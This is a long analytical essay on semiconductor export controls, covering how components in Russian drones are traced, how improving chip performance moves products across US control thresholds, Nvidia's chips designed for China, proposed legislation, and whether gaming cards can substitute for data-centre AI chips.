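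When a cheap part stops reporting, there is also nobody to ask about it. A data-centre operator can look up which server a missing processor was in, but cheap parts reach Russia through three or four intermediaries, according to Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions envoy. Some may first have been used legitimately in computers. Harting, a German manufacturer, says in The Insider's Russian-language report *В российских беспилотниках и ракетах, атакующих Украину, нашли новые европейские комплектующие* (2026) that people can salvage connectors from civilian equipment, after which they are very hard to trace.

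### Serial numbers and silicon fingerprints

Investigators currently depend mostly on printed markings. HUR recognised the missile's Jetson by the code TE980M-A1, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*. Such a code identifies the model, and a date code narrows it to a batch, but neither normally identifies the individual unit. Markings are also easy to remove or fake. Vlasiuk says in *Western-made parts keep ending up in Russian and Iranian weapons* that destroying them is increasingly common. When journalists asked Infineon about a transistor with its logo and a 2025 date, the company said the part was most likely counterfeit.

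A serial number stored inside the chip is harder to remove. Factories already write one into many microcontrollers during testing, at almost no cost, and an investigator can read it if the chip still works. The number helps little unless the manufacturer and its distributors recorded which numbers went to which customer. A counterfeiter can also make another chip return the same number.

Manufacturing variation can give a chip an identity that is much harder to copy. Engineers call a circuit that uses this variation a physically unclonable function. One common version contains pairs of circuits with the same design, and tiny accidental differences in production make one circuit in each pair slightly faster. Comparing the speeds in 256 pairs gives 256 bits. The factory records these bits, or enough of them to recognise the chip later. Heat and age change a few bits, so the check accepts a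 close match. If the original chip usually matched its record in about 240 bits, and an unrelated chip in about 128, the check would be very unlikely to confuse them.

The factory still has to read and store something for every chip, which takes time on a test machine, just as loading a key does. Diodes also lack the necessary circuits.

### DARPA's one-cent tag

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to solve a related problem with a programme called SHIELD, which aimed to keep counterfeit chips, such as worn-out ones resold as new by dealers, out of American military equipment. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes a "dielet", a chip 100 micrometres square (about as wide as a human hair) that would go inside another chip's packaging. It would contain encryption, a radio link and tamper sensors, and would break if anyone tried to remove it. In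 2015 DARPA expected each dielet to have up to 100,000 transistors and cost a fraction of a cent.

The tag has no battery. In the version that the research institute SRI built, which Kane, Braun and colleagues, in *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, describe, a check works roughly like this:

1. During production, the maker gives each tag a 64-bit identity number and a 256-bit secret key, and stores both on a secure server.
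2. An inspector holds a reader, linked to a phone or tablet, very close to the part. Radio waves from the reader power the tag.
3. The server sends a challenge, and the tag encrypts it with its key.
4. The server compares the answer with the one it expects, and the phone displays a pass or a fail.

This took one or two seconds. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) presented a working tag inside the package of a Xilinx chip. This is a relevant type of part, because Ukraine has traced Xilinx products, among others, through the United Arab Emirates to Russian Geran-2 drones.

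The one-cent target looks plausible for the silicon. A second team, led by Northrop Grumman, got about four million tags from each wafer, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2017). If a processed wafer cost $8,000, the silicon in each tag would cost 0.2 cents. But someone also has to pick up each tag, which is smaller than a grain of sand, and fix it in a package, which the same article calls "challenging". SRI proposed that chipmakers send their products to a special facility for this and back, so shipping and handling could easily have cost more than the tag.

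A one-cent tag is cheap for a microcontroller but not for every part in a drone. It would add 0.2% to the price of a $5 chip but 20% to the price of a five-cent diode. For ten billion microcontrollers a year, the tags would cost $100 million, while the $2 security parts would cost $20 billion.

SHIELD's managers reported reaching technology readiness level 6, which means a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. In AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, programme manager Serge Leef put the tag's cost at under one cent, against 25 cents or more for existing security devices. He was still looking for organisations to take over the tag, and one large defence contractor was considering it. According to a contractor's press release in Newsday's *Northrop Grumman-led team is taking aim at counterfeit electronics*, the tag would be released commercially in 2019. DARPA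 now lists the programme as complete and names no company that uses the tag. The one-cent price was therefore a target and an estimate, and it seems no one tested it by buying tags in bulk.

A start-up called DUST Identity makes a non-electronic tag, a coating of microscopic diamonds whose random pattern acts as a fingerprint, according to Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019). The coating could go on a connector or a bearing as well as on a chip.

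| Identifier | Parts it suits | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed code | Most parts | Model, and often week of production | Smugglers can remove it and counterfeiters can print it |
| Serial number in the chip | Chips with some permanent memory | Which unit it is | Another chip can copy it |
| Manufacturing variation | Chips with suitable circuits | Which unit it is, with strong proof | The chip must still work |
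| Passive radio tag | Parts with room in the package | Which unit it is, and signs of tampering | Fragile, and readable only at very close range |
| Diamond coating | Almost any solid part | Which unit it is | Someone might scrape it off |

### Tracing a part and locating it

All of these identifiers help an investigator who already has the part, but none can locate a crate of microcontrollers in a warehouse in Hong Kong. A customs officer could read the tags in a suspicious shipment only after deciding which crate to open. A genuine part would pass SHIELD's test wherever it ended up, so the officer would also need a record of where each part was supposed to go.

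Knowing a part's location is most useful before a factory installs it, when officials might still seize it. Tracing a part found in a drone comes too late to stop that drone, but it may help stop later deliveries, because Russia has to keep buying. Suppose a manufacturer sold a batch of 100,000 microcontrollers to 200 customers. The date code would leave an investigator with 200 possible sources, but a serial number recorded at the sale would identify which customer bought the part. If the part is only six months old, that customer is probably still in business. The manufacturer could then stop supplying it, as the Swiss company u-blox says it does with buyers who pass its products to Russia.

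Tracing often stops at the first person who kept no record. Investigators took eight Lithuanian SIM cards from Russian drones, and the phone company could confirm that someone had bought and activated them in 2024. It couldn't supply verified names because Lithuania didn't require identification for prepaid cards until January 2025. When three or four intermediaries stand between the factory and Russia, a serial number may lead only to the first, and investigators need invoices and bank records to find the rest. Ukrainian prosecutors have sent other countries 28 requests for legal assistance in tracing the supply chains. One request can cover many parts, but 28 is still few compared with 16,000 components, and better serial numbers wouldn't make foreign authorities respond faster.

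Officials can sometimes act without tracing individual parts. In August 2024 Russia imported $137 million of goods in one tier of the high-priority list from India, up from $10 million or less in a typical month of 2023. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July that they risked sanctions. In September these imports fell by about 95%, to $7 million. Ordinary trade statistics showed where the problem was, but they would be little help against a dealer who sends a few hundred Jetson modules by courier.

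For parts with a protected key, a one-time online check is an option between tracing and continuous tracking. Infineon puts a key in some of its chips at the factory, and the company that builds the finished product must go online once to get a certificate before it can load its own security settings. A chipmaker could record who asked for each certificate and refuse suspicious buyers. The record would give investigators a name and a date from shortly before the part went into a product, even if the product never went online again. A smuggler could get around the check by having a front company in Malaysia unlock the chips before sending them on, but that company would be on record as the last known user.

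## How rising performance moves chips across the control line

Most parts found in Russian drones are far too slow for 3A090 to cover. Gaming cards and the fastest AI modules are much closer to the control line, and some cards are already over it. If the line stays where it is while chips improve, rules written for a few expensive processors will gradually apply to cheaper products that are harder to track.

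### What a dollar buys

The most recent measurement is *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware. It divides the combined TPP of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From 2023 to 2025, this ratio rose by about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years, though the true annual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 66%.

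The effect on prices compounds:

price after t years = price today ÷ 2<sup>t ÷ halving time</sup>

If the price of a given level of performance halves every two years, a capability that costs $30,000 today will cost $7,500 after four years and about $940 after ten. If performance per dollar instead grows 49% a year, the ten-year price would be about $560. The range of plausible rates gives ten-year prices from $190 to $1,400.

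Individual chips don't get cheaper this quickly. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, only 13% less. Nearly all the improvement came from buyers switching to newer chips, so it was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips replaced older ones. The newest data-centre chips also cost more than their predecessors because they are much more powerful. A fixed control line therefore covers cheaper products mainly when gaming cards and small modules reach speeds that once required a server chip.

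Gaming cards have not followed the same trend. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds and launch prices for its top card in each of the last three generations.

| Card | Year | Launch price | TPP | TPP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | $1,499 | 2,270 | 1.5 |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | $1,599 | 5,280 | 3.3 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | $1,999 | 6,704 | 3.4 |

TPP per dollar more than doubled in the first step and barely changed in the second. The next card down, the RTX 5080, has a TPP of about 3,600, only 15% more than the RTX 4080 had in 2022. TPP would have to rise by another third to reach 4,800, where the exemption for consumer chips ends. If it grew 49% a year, a successor at the same price would reach that line in under nine months, but at 15% per generation it would take two more generations, or at least four years. The Jetson Thor robot module would reach 4,800 with only 16%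 more speed, so its next version could easily cross the line. More consumer products are likely to cross it before 2030, but probably a few expensive ones at a time.

### When prices rise instead

In 2026, prices rose sharply, against the trend. Kundu, in *A $5,000 RTX 5090?*, found most RTX 5090s selling for $2,500 to $3,500 about a year after launch. Under the two-year rule, that performance would have cost about $1,400. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that graphics card prices rose 35% in three months. The cheapest RTX 5050, an entry-level card, cost $420 in the United States, 68% above its list price. In early November, Leong reported in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month* (2026) that the industry expected further increases of up to $500.

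Renting data-centre chips also became more expensive. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200 and 35% for the older H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) attributes the increases to rapidly growing demand and to shortages of electricity, memory and chipmaking capacity.

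Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025 and uses a single price for most chips, so it doesn't reflect any of this. The 49% figure is good evidence about the years it covers but a poor forecast of what a buyer will pay in 2027. A shortage also doesn't move any chip back under the line, because the legal limit is based on speed, not price. An RTX 5090 is controlled whether it costs $2,000 or $5,000, though fewer people can afford one at the higher price.

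### Chips built to fit

The October 2022 rules applied to a chip only if it had both a speed score of at least 4,800, calculated much as TPP is now, and connections to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s). Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and 600 GB/s connections. Within weeks Nvidia launched the A800 for China, which did arithmetic just as fast but had 400 GB/s connections. Nvidia then released the H800, an H100 with its connections cut from 900 GB/s to 400.

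Slower connections hinder training when thousands of chips work on one model together, which is presumably why BIS included the connection-speed test. But slowing the connections didn't reduce the chip's other capabilities. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with one for performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Since the A800 and H800 were otherwise as fast as the originals, both became controlled. BIS also required exporters to notify it before shipping chips in a "gray zone" just below the main limits.

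Nvidia cut arithmetic speed instead in its next design for China, the H20. The chip's TPP is just under the limit of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, just under the 3.2 limit for slower chips. But its memory can move 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Memory speed is particularly important for running a finished model, because the chip has to keep reading the model's data from memory as it generates output.

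By Epoch AI's figures, Chinese buyers spent about $18.5 billion on H20s between early 2024 and September 2025, even though a dollar spent on an H20 bought only about a third as much TPP as a dollar spent on an H100. Their willingness to pay that price suggests that the chip's value lay largely in something TPP doesn't measure. It doesn't prove that the H20 was as useful as an H100, because the buyers had few legal alternatives.

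In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's similar MI308. Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed, which closed the gap in the 2023 rules. The administration reversed the decision in July, and both companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales, according to iDNES.cz's *Nvidia výrazně navýšila tržby i zisk, investoři mají přesto obavy*. By then Nvidia was preparing a Blackwell chip for China that would be faster than the H20.

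BIS took about a year to restrict the A800 and about 15 months to restrict the H20. A chipmaker can sell many chips in that time, so designing a chip to stay just within the limit is profitable even if it can be sold only briefly.

### Gaming cards over the line

The RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022, days after the first rules appeared. Its speed score was above 4,800, but the rules did not cover it because it connects to other cards only through an ordinary computer slot, at far below 600 GB/s. When BIS dropped the connection test a year later, the card became controlled without any change to its design.

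A company that uses NAC, the licence exception for such cards, must notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping one to China. If BIS objects, the company has to apply for an ordinary licence. Using the exception is quicker than applying for a licence, but the company can't promise delivery until BIS has replied.

Nvidia chose to build slower consumer cards for China instead. By Nvidia's published speeds, the RTX 4090 D has a TPP of about 4,710 and the RTX 5090 D about 4,750, so both stay under the 4,800 line and need no notice. In August 2025 Nvidia released a second version of the 5090 D with less memory and a memory bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s, down from 1,792. That is just below the 1,400 GB/s limit that American legislators have since proposed for data-centre chips.

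### Terms for the H200

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set export thresholds that some existing chips already met. It will consider exports to China case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well below both limits, at about 15,830 and 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, is just below the TPP limit, so BIS probably chose that limit with the MI325X in mind.

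According to the rule's summary, this treatment applies only to chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Exporters must also explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. These conditions are meant for ordinary commercial products, and they make it harder to design another chip specifically for the Chinese market, as Nvidia did with the H20. The easier terms also cover only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in another country.

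The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which Tang and Tran describe as the previous limit on what Chinese firms could legally buy. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

Few of the chips reached Chinese data centres at first, because Beijing restricted imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 and its other licensed Hopper chips (the generation before Blackwell) to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The company gave no reason for stopping the sales, which the control line still permits.

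### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress may soon replace these terms. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (Banks, Warren and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tiers of data-centre chips. "Covered" chips include those above the current lower limits and any with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s. "Restricted" chips have a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 21. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the restricted tier instead begins at a TPP of 4,800, or lower if the chip is dense enough.

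Commerce would have to deny every application to send either kind to China until two weeks after it gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. It could then license covered chips, but not restricted ones, with 30 days' notice to Congress. In June 2026, Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, filed a House version with the same limits. The table shows how those limits would apply to five chips.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Tier |
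|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Covered, because of its memory |
| H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 | Covered |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Restricted |
| An exact match for the H200, launched in 2027 | 15,830 | 4,800 | Restricted |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,792 | Neither, because it is a gaming card |

The date rule targets the practice that began with the A800. If Nvidia designed a new server chip for China to sit just under 21,000, its launch date alone would put it in the restricted tier. An H20-style chip could still avoid that tier, because the test for restricted chips doesn't include memory, but it would need a licence as a covered chip.

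The bill would also make its limits hard to change. BIS could not adjust them until two years after Commerce submits the strategy, and would then have to consult Congress and win a majority vote of an interagency committee before making any change. At 49% a year, performance per dollar more than doubles in two years. Consumer products would stay outside the Act because, like the tracking bill, it exempts gaming cards however fast they become.

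Eastland reports an 18-month minimum for the block on Blackwell-class chips. Neither published version includes that minimum, so the final defence bill may treat restricted chips differently.

### Fixed and moving lines

These changes reflect a choice about what the line should do. A fixed line caps the speed of the chips China can buy. That makes sense if a particular level of capability is dangerous no matter who else has it, such as enough computing power to train a model that helps design biological weapons. But each year a fixed line would cover more products and more buyers, and BIS would have to check many sales that matter little.

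A moving line keeps China a certain distance behind the best American chips. That distance can be expressed in years:

delay = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(speed of the leading chip ÷ speed of the permitted chip)

If leading chips double in speed every two years, a limit of 21,000 is about a year and a half behind the B200's 36,000. Raising the limit at the same rate would keep that lag constant, but after ten years the permitted chips would be 32 times as fast as those permitted today. If the limit stayed at 21,000, the leading chip would by then be about 55 times as fast as any chip China could legally buy from American firms.

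Tang and Tran complain that the government has never decided whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow it or merely shape how it develops. The record supports them, as the 4,800 threshold has barely moved since 2022, while BIS raised the maximum speed of chips it would consider for sale to China almost ninefold in one step.

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why neither kind of line is obviously right. As costs fall, more people can afford a given capability (the access effect), and the biggest spenders can reach capabilities that nobody had before (the performance effect).

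Suppose a leading company spends $100 million on chips and a smaller rival spends $10 million. If the price of computing power halves every two years, the rival can buy as much as the leader has now in about six and a half years. By then, the leader can buy ten times as much as it has now for the same $100 million, so it still has ten times the rival's computing power. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments some time to prepare before others catch up.

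How useful a lead is depends on the danger. A leader that finds a new kind of cyberattack may be able to help repair vulnerable software before smaller groups discover the same attack. A lead helps less when a weapon is hard to defend against, or when a capability is already good enough for its purpose. Once a cheap chip lets a drone recognise a tank reliably, a better chip on the other side does little to protect the tank. The argument for a moving line is therefore strongest for competition between the largest AI models and weakest for small processors in weapons.

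### What else a line could measure

Speed is only one possible basis for a line. Legislators and BIS have tried at least three others, and each has a different weakness.

| Basis of the line | What it catches well | How to get around it | What happens as chips improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip's speed | Chips suited to training large models | Cut the speed and keep fast memory, as in the H20 | It catches cheaper products |
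| Memory bandwidth | Chips suited to running large models | Use slower memory and more chips | It also catches cheaper products, but more slowly |
| Intended market | Server chips, without involving households | Put gaming cards in a data centre | Exempt products become more powerful |
| A buyer's total computing power | Large collections of controlled chips | Divide the computing among several companies or sites | It catches smaller buyers |

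Adding a memory bandwidth limit to a speed limit is useful because a chip designer then has to give up something on both. The Overwatch Act sets its memory limit at 1,400 GB/s. The GAIN AI Act, an earlier bill that would have given American buyers first choice of advanced chips, had the same limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* points out that limits of this kind covered the H20. Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, so the limit would need revising less often. But the RTX 5090 already exceeds 1,400 GB/s, so a memory limit with no exemption for consumers would catch it too.

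Of the four, only a limit on total computing power deals directly with buyers who collect many slower chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let most buyers import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, and a buyer could have used the allowance again each year. The November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP applies to the computing power a data centre supplies to Chinese companies. Operators already above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

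Total limits also become stricter over time. At the average price in early 2023, 12 million TPP would have cost about $21 million. By the end of 2025 it cost about $8.6 million, and four more years at 49% annual growth would bring it to about $1.7 million. A rule written for large AI developers would then apply to fairly small companies, unless BIS raised the limit.

Buyers can also divide their work. Tang and Tran report a view among export-control specialists that if a developer could spread a job over ten clusters, regulators might need a threshold ten times lower to notice it. For the November rule, that would be 1.2 million TPP, or about 76 H100s, which would bring many universities and start-ups under scrutiny. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS has dealt with part of the problem by counting linked data centres together and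 including access through intermediaries. Separate rentals under different names would be much harder to add up.

The November rule also depends on the older speed line, because it covers only data centres that use chips from 3A090 and related classes. About 1,800 RTX 5090s would exceed 12 million TPP, as would about 3,300 RTX 5080s. But a data centre of any size built entirely from RTX 5080s would fall outside the rule, because those chips are not in the covered classes.

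## Whether many cheap chips can replace a few expensive ones

A data centre full of RTX 5080s would escape the November 2026 rule, but that matters only if the cards can do the work BIS wants to restrict. On paper, between four and five of them match an H100. Whether they can replace one in practice depends mostly on how much data the chips must exchange while they work. An engineer can train an image recogniser for a drone on a single card, and a chatbot company can send different users' questions to different machines. Training a large model this way is harder because thousands of chips work on the same model and must keep sharing their results.

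### What limits a group of chips

Memory is usually the first obstacle. A model consists largely of numbers called parameters, all of which the chips have to hold in memory. Running a model at 8-bit precision takes about one byte per parameter. Training commonly takes about 16, because the software also stores corrections and running averages for each parameter. A model with 30 billion parameters therefore needs about 30 GB to run and 480 GB to train. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has 32 GB, while Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell data-centre chip, has 288 GB. Training this model would take at least 15 RTX 5090s or two B300s, and more in practice to leave room for working data.

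Splitting a model across chips, called "sharding", takes extra time because each chip must repeatedly fetch the parts it doesn't hold. B300s in the same server can send each other 900 GB/s in each direction, while an RTX 5090 communicates through an ordinary computer slot at about 64 GB/s. Nvidia's software widens the gap by letting only data-centre chips access each other's memory directly, so data moving between gaming cards has to pass through the central processor (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, *Whack-a-Chip*, 2024). The restriction is in the driver, and in 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp. released a modified driver that removed it from the RTX 4090.

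More chips also mean more breakdowns. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. With five times as many equally reliable chips, there would be an interruption about every 37 minutes. Training software saves its progress regularly, so a failure doesn't ruin the run, but each restart wastes time. IAPS lists further problems with gaming cards, including their drivers, shape and limited warranties, and judges that a substantial engineering effort could manage them.

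### The same theoretical speed, built two ways

A server with eight B300s can do about 18,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. An RTX 5090 can do 419 trillion, so 43 of them match the server's rated speed.

The cheapest RTX 5090 at a large American retailer cost $6,599 in mid-November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. At that price, 43 cards cost about $284,000. They also need about six host machines with processors, memory and fast network connections. Assuming each host costs $25,000, the total is about $434,000. A B300 server costs about $550,000 in the United States, according to an April 2026 Reuters story in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

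The cards draw up to 575 watts each, or about 25 kW together, and the hosts might add 6 kW. Nvidia lists 14 kW for its version of the B300 server.

The speed lost to communication depends on the model and the software, so any single figure is only illustrative. Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model trains in rounds of 250,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a round needs 4.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations. At 40% of theoretical speed, a realistic rate, the B300 server finishes the arithmetic in 6.25 seconds. The cards take twice as long because training software normally adds up its results at 32-bit precision to limit rounding errors, and Nvidia restricts its gaming cards to half speed for that step.

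The chips also need time to exchange data. With a common form of sharding, each chip collects the full set of parameters twice per round and passes on corrections once. At two bytes per parameter, about 180 GB goes through each chip's link. This takes 0.2 seconds at 900 GB/s and 3.6 seconds at 50 GB/s, a reasonable speed for well-connected gaming cards.

| | 43 RTX 5090s in six machines | Eight B300s in one server |
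|---|---|---|
| Theoretical 16-bit speed, in trillions of operations a second | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Purchase price in the United States | About $434,000 | About $550,000 |
| Power | About 31 kW | About 14 kW |
| Total memory | 1,376 GB | 2,304 GB |
| Total memory bandwidth | 77,000 GB/s | 64,000 GB/s |
| Time for one training round | 16.1 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| Share of that time spent on communication | 22% | 3% |

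The server trains this model two and a half times as fast as cards with the same theoretical speed. Matching it with RTX 5090s would cost about $1.1 million, twice the price of the server, and would take more than five times as much electricity for the same work. Even at the card's launch price of $1,999, it would cost about $590,000.

Good software can overlap some of the communication with the arithmetic. Even if it overlapped all of it, the server would still be twice as fast as the cards, because of the half-speed step. If the data had to go through the central processor and moved at only 25 GB/s, the cards would spend 37% of their time on communication. The price of the server is also uncertain. *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* (Thubron) gives an American price of around $400,000, which would make the server cheaper than the cards even before counting their loss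 of speed.

The cost comparison is different in China, where buyers can't legally get a B300. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports asking prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American level. If a server costs $3.4 million, RTX 5090s are the better purchase for this job at any price up to about $28,000 each. The controls have therefore made gaming cards economical for some training work that no American company would sensibly do on them.

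### Running a finished model

A group of cheap chips does better at running models, where memory speed matters most. For a single user, the limit is roughly:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters read for each token

Compressed to four bits per parameter, the 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 GB and fits on one RTX 5090. The card's bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s allows about 119 tokens a second, while a B300's 8,000 GB/s allows about 533. Including a share of the host machine, the card costs about $10,100 and the B300 about $68,750. That works out to about 12 tokens a second per $1,000 for the card and about 8 for the B300, even though the card sells for more than three times its launch price.

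A busy service narrows this gap by answering many users at once. Each time the chip reads the parameters, it can use them for several answers, so arithmetic speed matters more, and so does spare memory for each user's conversation. Large models are also awkward to fit on small cards. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which at 8 bits each would need 21 RTX 5090s but only three B300s.

Chinese companies are now buying millions of cheaper chips to use in place of expensive ones. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, an export-compliant card for professional workstations, at about $11,400 each (*ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, The Indian Express). Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million. The buyers want the cards mainly to run models.

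The RTX Pro 5500 is appealing largely because of its memory. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* reports that it has as many general-purpose processing cores as the RTX 5090 but 84 GB of memory. The price of another workstation card, with 96 GB, rose in China from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 during 2026, and Thubron says the card appeals to AI start-ups because of that memory.

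Chinese buyers had shown much less interest a year earlier in a similar product, Nvidia's RTX 6000D. It was built to comply with American rules and lacks the fast links between chips that data-centre products have. Tom's Hardware's *Why nobody is buying Nvidia 6000D in China* relays complaints that the card was expensive for what it did, and says that a grey-market RTX 5090 cost half as much and by some measures ran models faster. The 6000D's market price in China has doubled since Nvidia discontinued it. According to The Indian Express, hopes of better chips have faded and computing power has stayed scarce, so whether a cheap chip is good enough seems to depend on what else a buyer can get.

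Nvidia may deliver only 5% to 10% of the cards requested, which for six million cards would be 300,000 to 600,000. If the card's TPP is just below 4,800, as its unrestricted status suggests, those deliveries would equal about 90,000 to 180,000 H100s in theoretical speed. That is a useful amount of computing power, but far less than the orders suggest.

Even a gaming card that can't train a large model can add to a company's training capacity by taking over other work. Suppose a company has 20,000 H200s and uses half for training and half to answer customers' questions. If cheaper cards answered the questions, the company could use all 20,000 H200s for training. Chinese officials seem to have a similar division in mind. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report that they would allow limited purchases of H200s for training, while asking companies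 to favour Chinese processors for running models.

### Small and specialised models

The links between chips don't matter for models that fit on one chip. A program that recognises vehicles in camera images may have a few tens of millions of parameters, and training it at 16 bytes per parameter takes under 1 GB of memory. A developer could train it on an old gaming card and install it on a Jetson module. A faster chip would shorten training and make it easier to try more designs, but the old card would still produce a working model.

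Adapting an existing large model also takes much less memory than training one from scratch. QLoRA, a method published in 2023, compresses the original parameters, leaves them fixed, and trains a small set of added parameters. It can adapt a 65-billion-parameter model on a single chip with 48 GB of memory. Chinese workshops have doubled the memory of RTX 4090 gaming cards from 24 GB to 48 GB and sold them. IAPS cites reports that workshops also rebuild gaming cards to fit servers, and that resellers stockpile them.

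Someone has to train the large model first, but many developers, including DeepSeek and Tencent, publish theirs for anyone to download. A military contractor that wanted a model for reading intercepted messages might therefore never need a large cluster.

### The IAPS forecast

IAPS made the most detailed attempt to work out how much a determined buyer could gain from gaming cards. It ran simulations of Chinese organisations collecting as many high-end cards as they could until 2035, and interviewed experts in distributed computing about how well the cards would work. It considered three scenarios:

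| Scenario | What the buyer does | How likely IAPS considered it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Imports cards legally, but not so many that the United States tightens its rules | Likely, if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly worked and policy on gaming cards stayed much the same |
| Massive investment | Spends heavily on legal imports and keeps broad access to the market | Implausible, because BIS would react; useful as an upper limit |
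| Improved enforcement | Has less access to legal imports and has to smuggle some cards | No likelihood given |

IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut the number by about two-thirds. The stockpile could be used to reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, quickly, and within five years to train a model with as much computation as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. It would not keep up with the leading developers, and it would provide at most about a fifth of the computing power that IAPS forecast from China's own chip production.

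The study estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. The estimate seems to compare one chip with one card, so the gap shouldn't be read as speed lost to communication. An H100 has three times the TPP of an RTX 4090, so theoretical speed alone could account for the 2025 figure. IAPS attributed the gap mainly to the cards' lower theoretical speed and memory bandwidth.

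IAPS made these forecasts before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. It found that gaming cards sold for under a tenth of the price and gave three to six times the theoretical speed per dollar, but that price advantage has since disappeared, at least in the United States. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $2.5 million for the processors in a rack of 72 B300s, or about $35,000 each. An RTX 5090 at $6,599 costs almost a fifth of that and gives about the same theoretical speed per dollar. At its launch price it would have given about three times as much, which is consistent with IAPS's finding, but the card's price has risen since then.

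The study was also right that Chinese buyers would use gaming cards for AI. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* says that AI companies used this card, a reduced version of the RTX 5090 for the Chinese market, as a workaround to train and run models. Jon Peddie Research's *Second best not good enough says China* says that its 24 GB of memory makes it unsuitable for serious AI work. That is fair for training a large model, since even the 30-billion-parameter example would need at least 20 of these cards. But the same model compressed to 15 GB would run comfortably on one.

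The three scenarios differ mainly in how the United States and the buyer behave, but it was China that stopped granting import permits for the card in May 2026. IAPS expected buyers to lose interest if Chinese chips became good enough, and Beijing's decision to favour domestic suppliers fits that. But buyers are still ordering Nvidia cards, which suggests they are less convinced than their government that Chinese chips are good enough.

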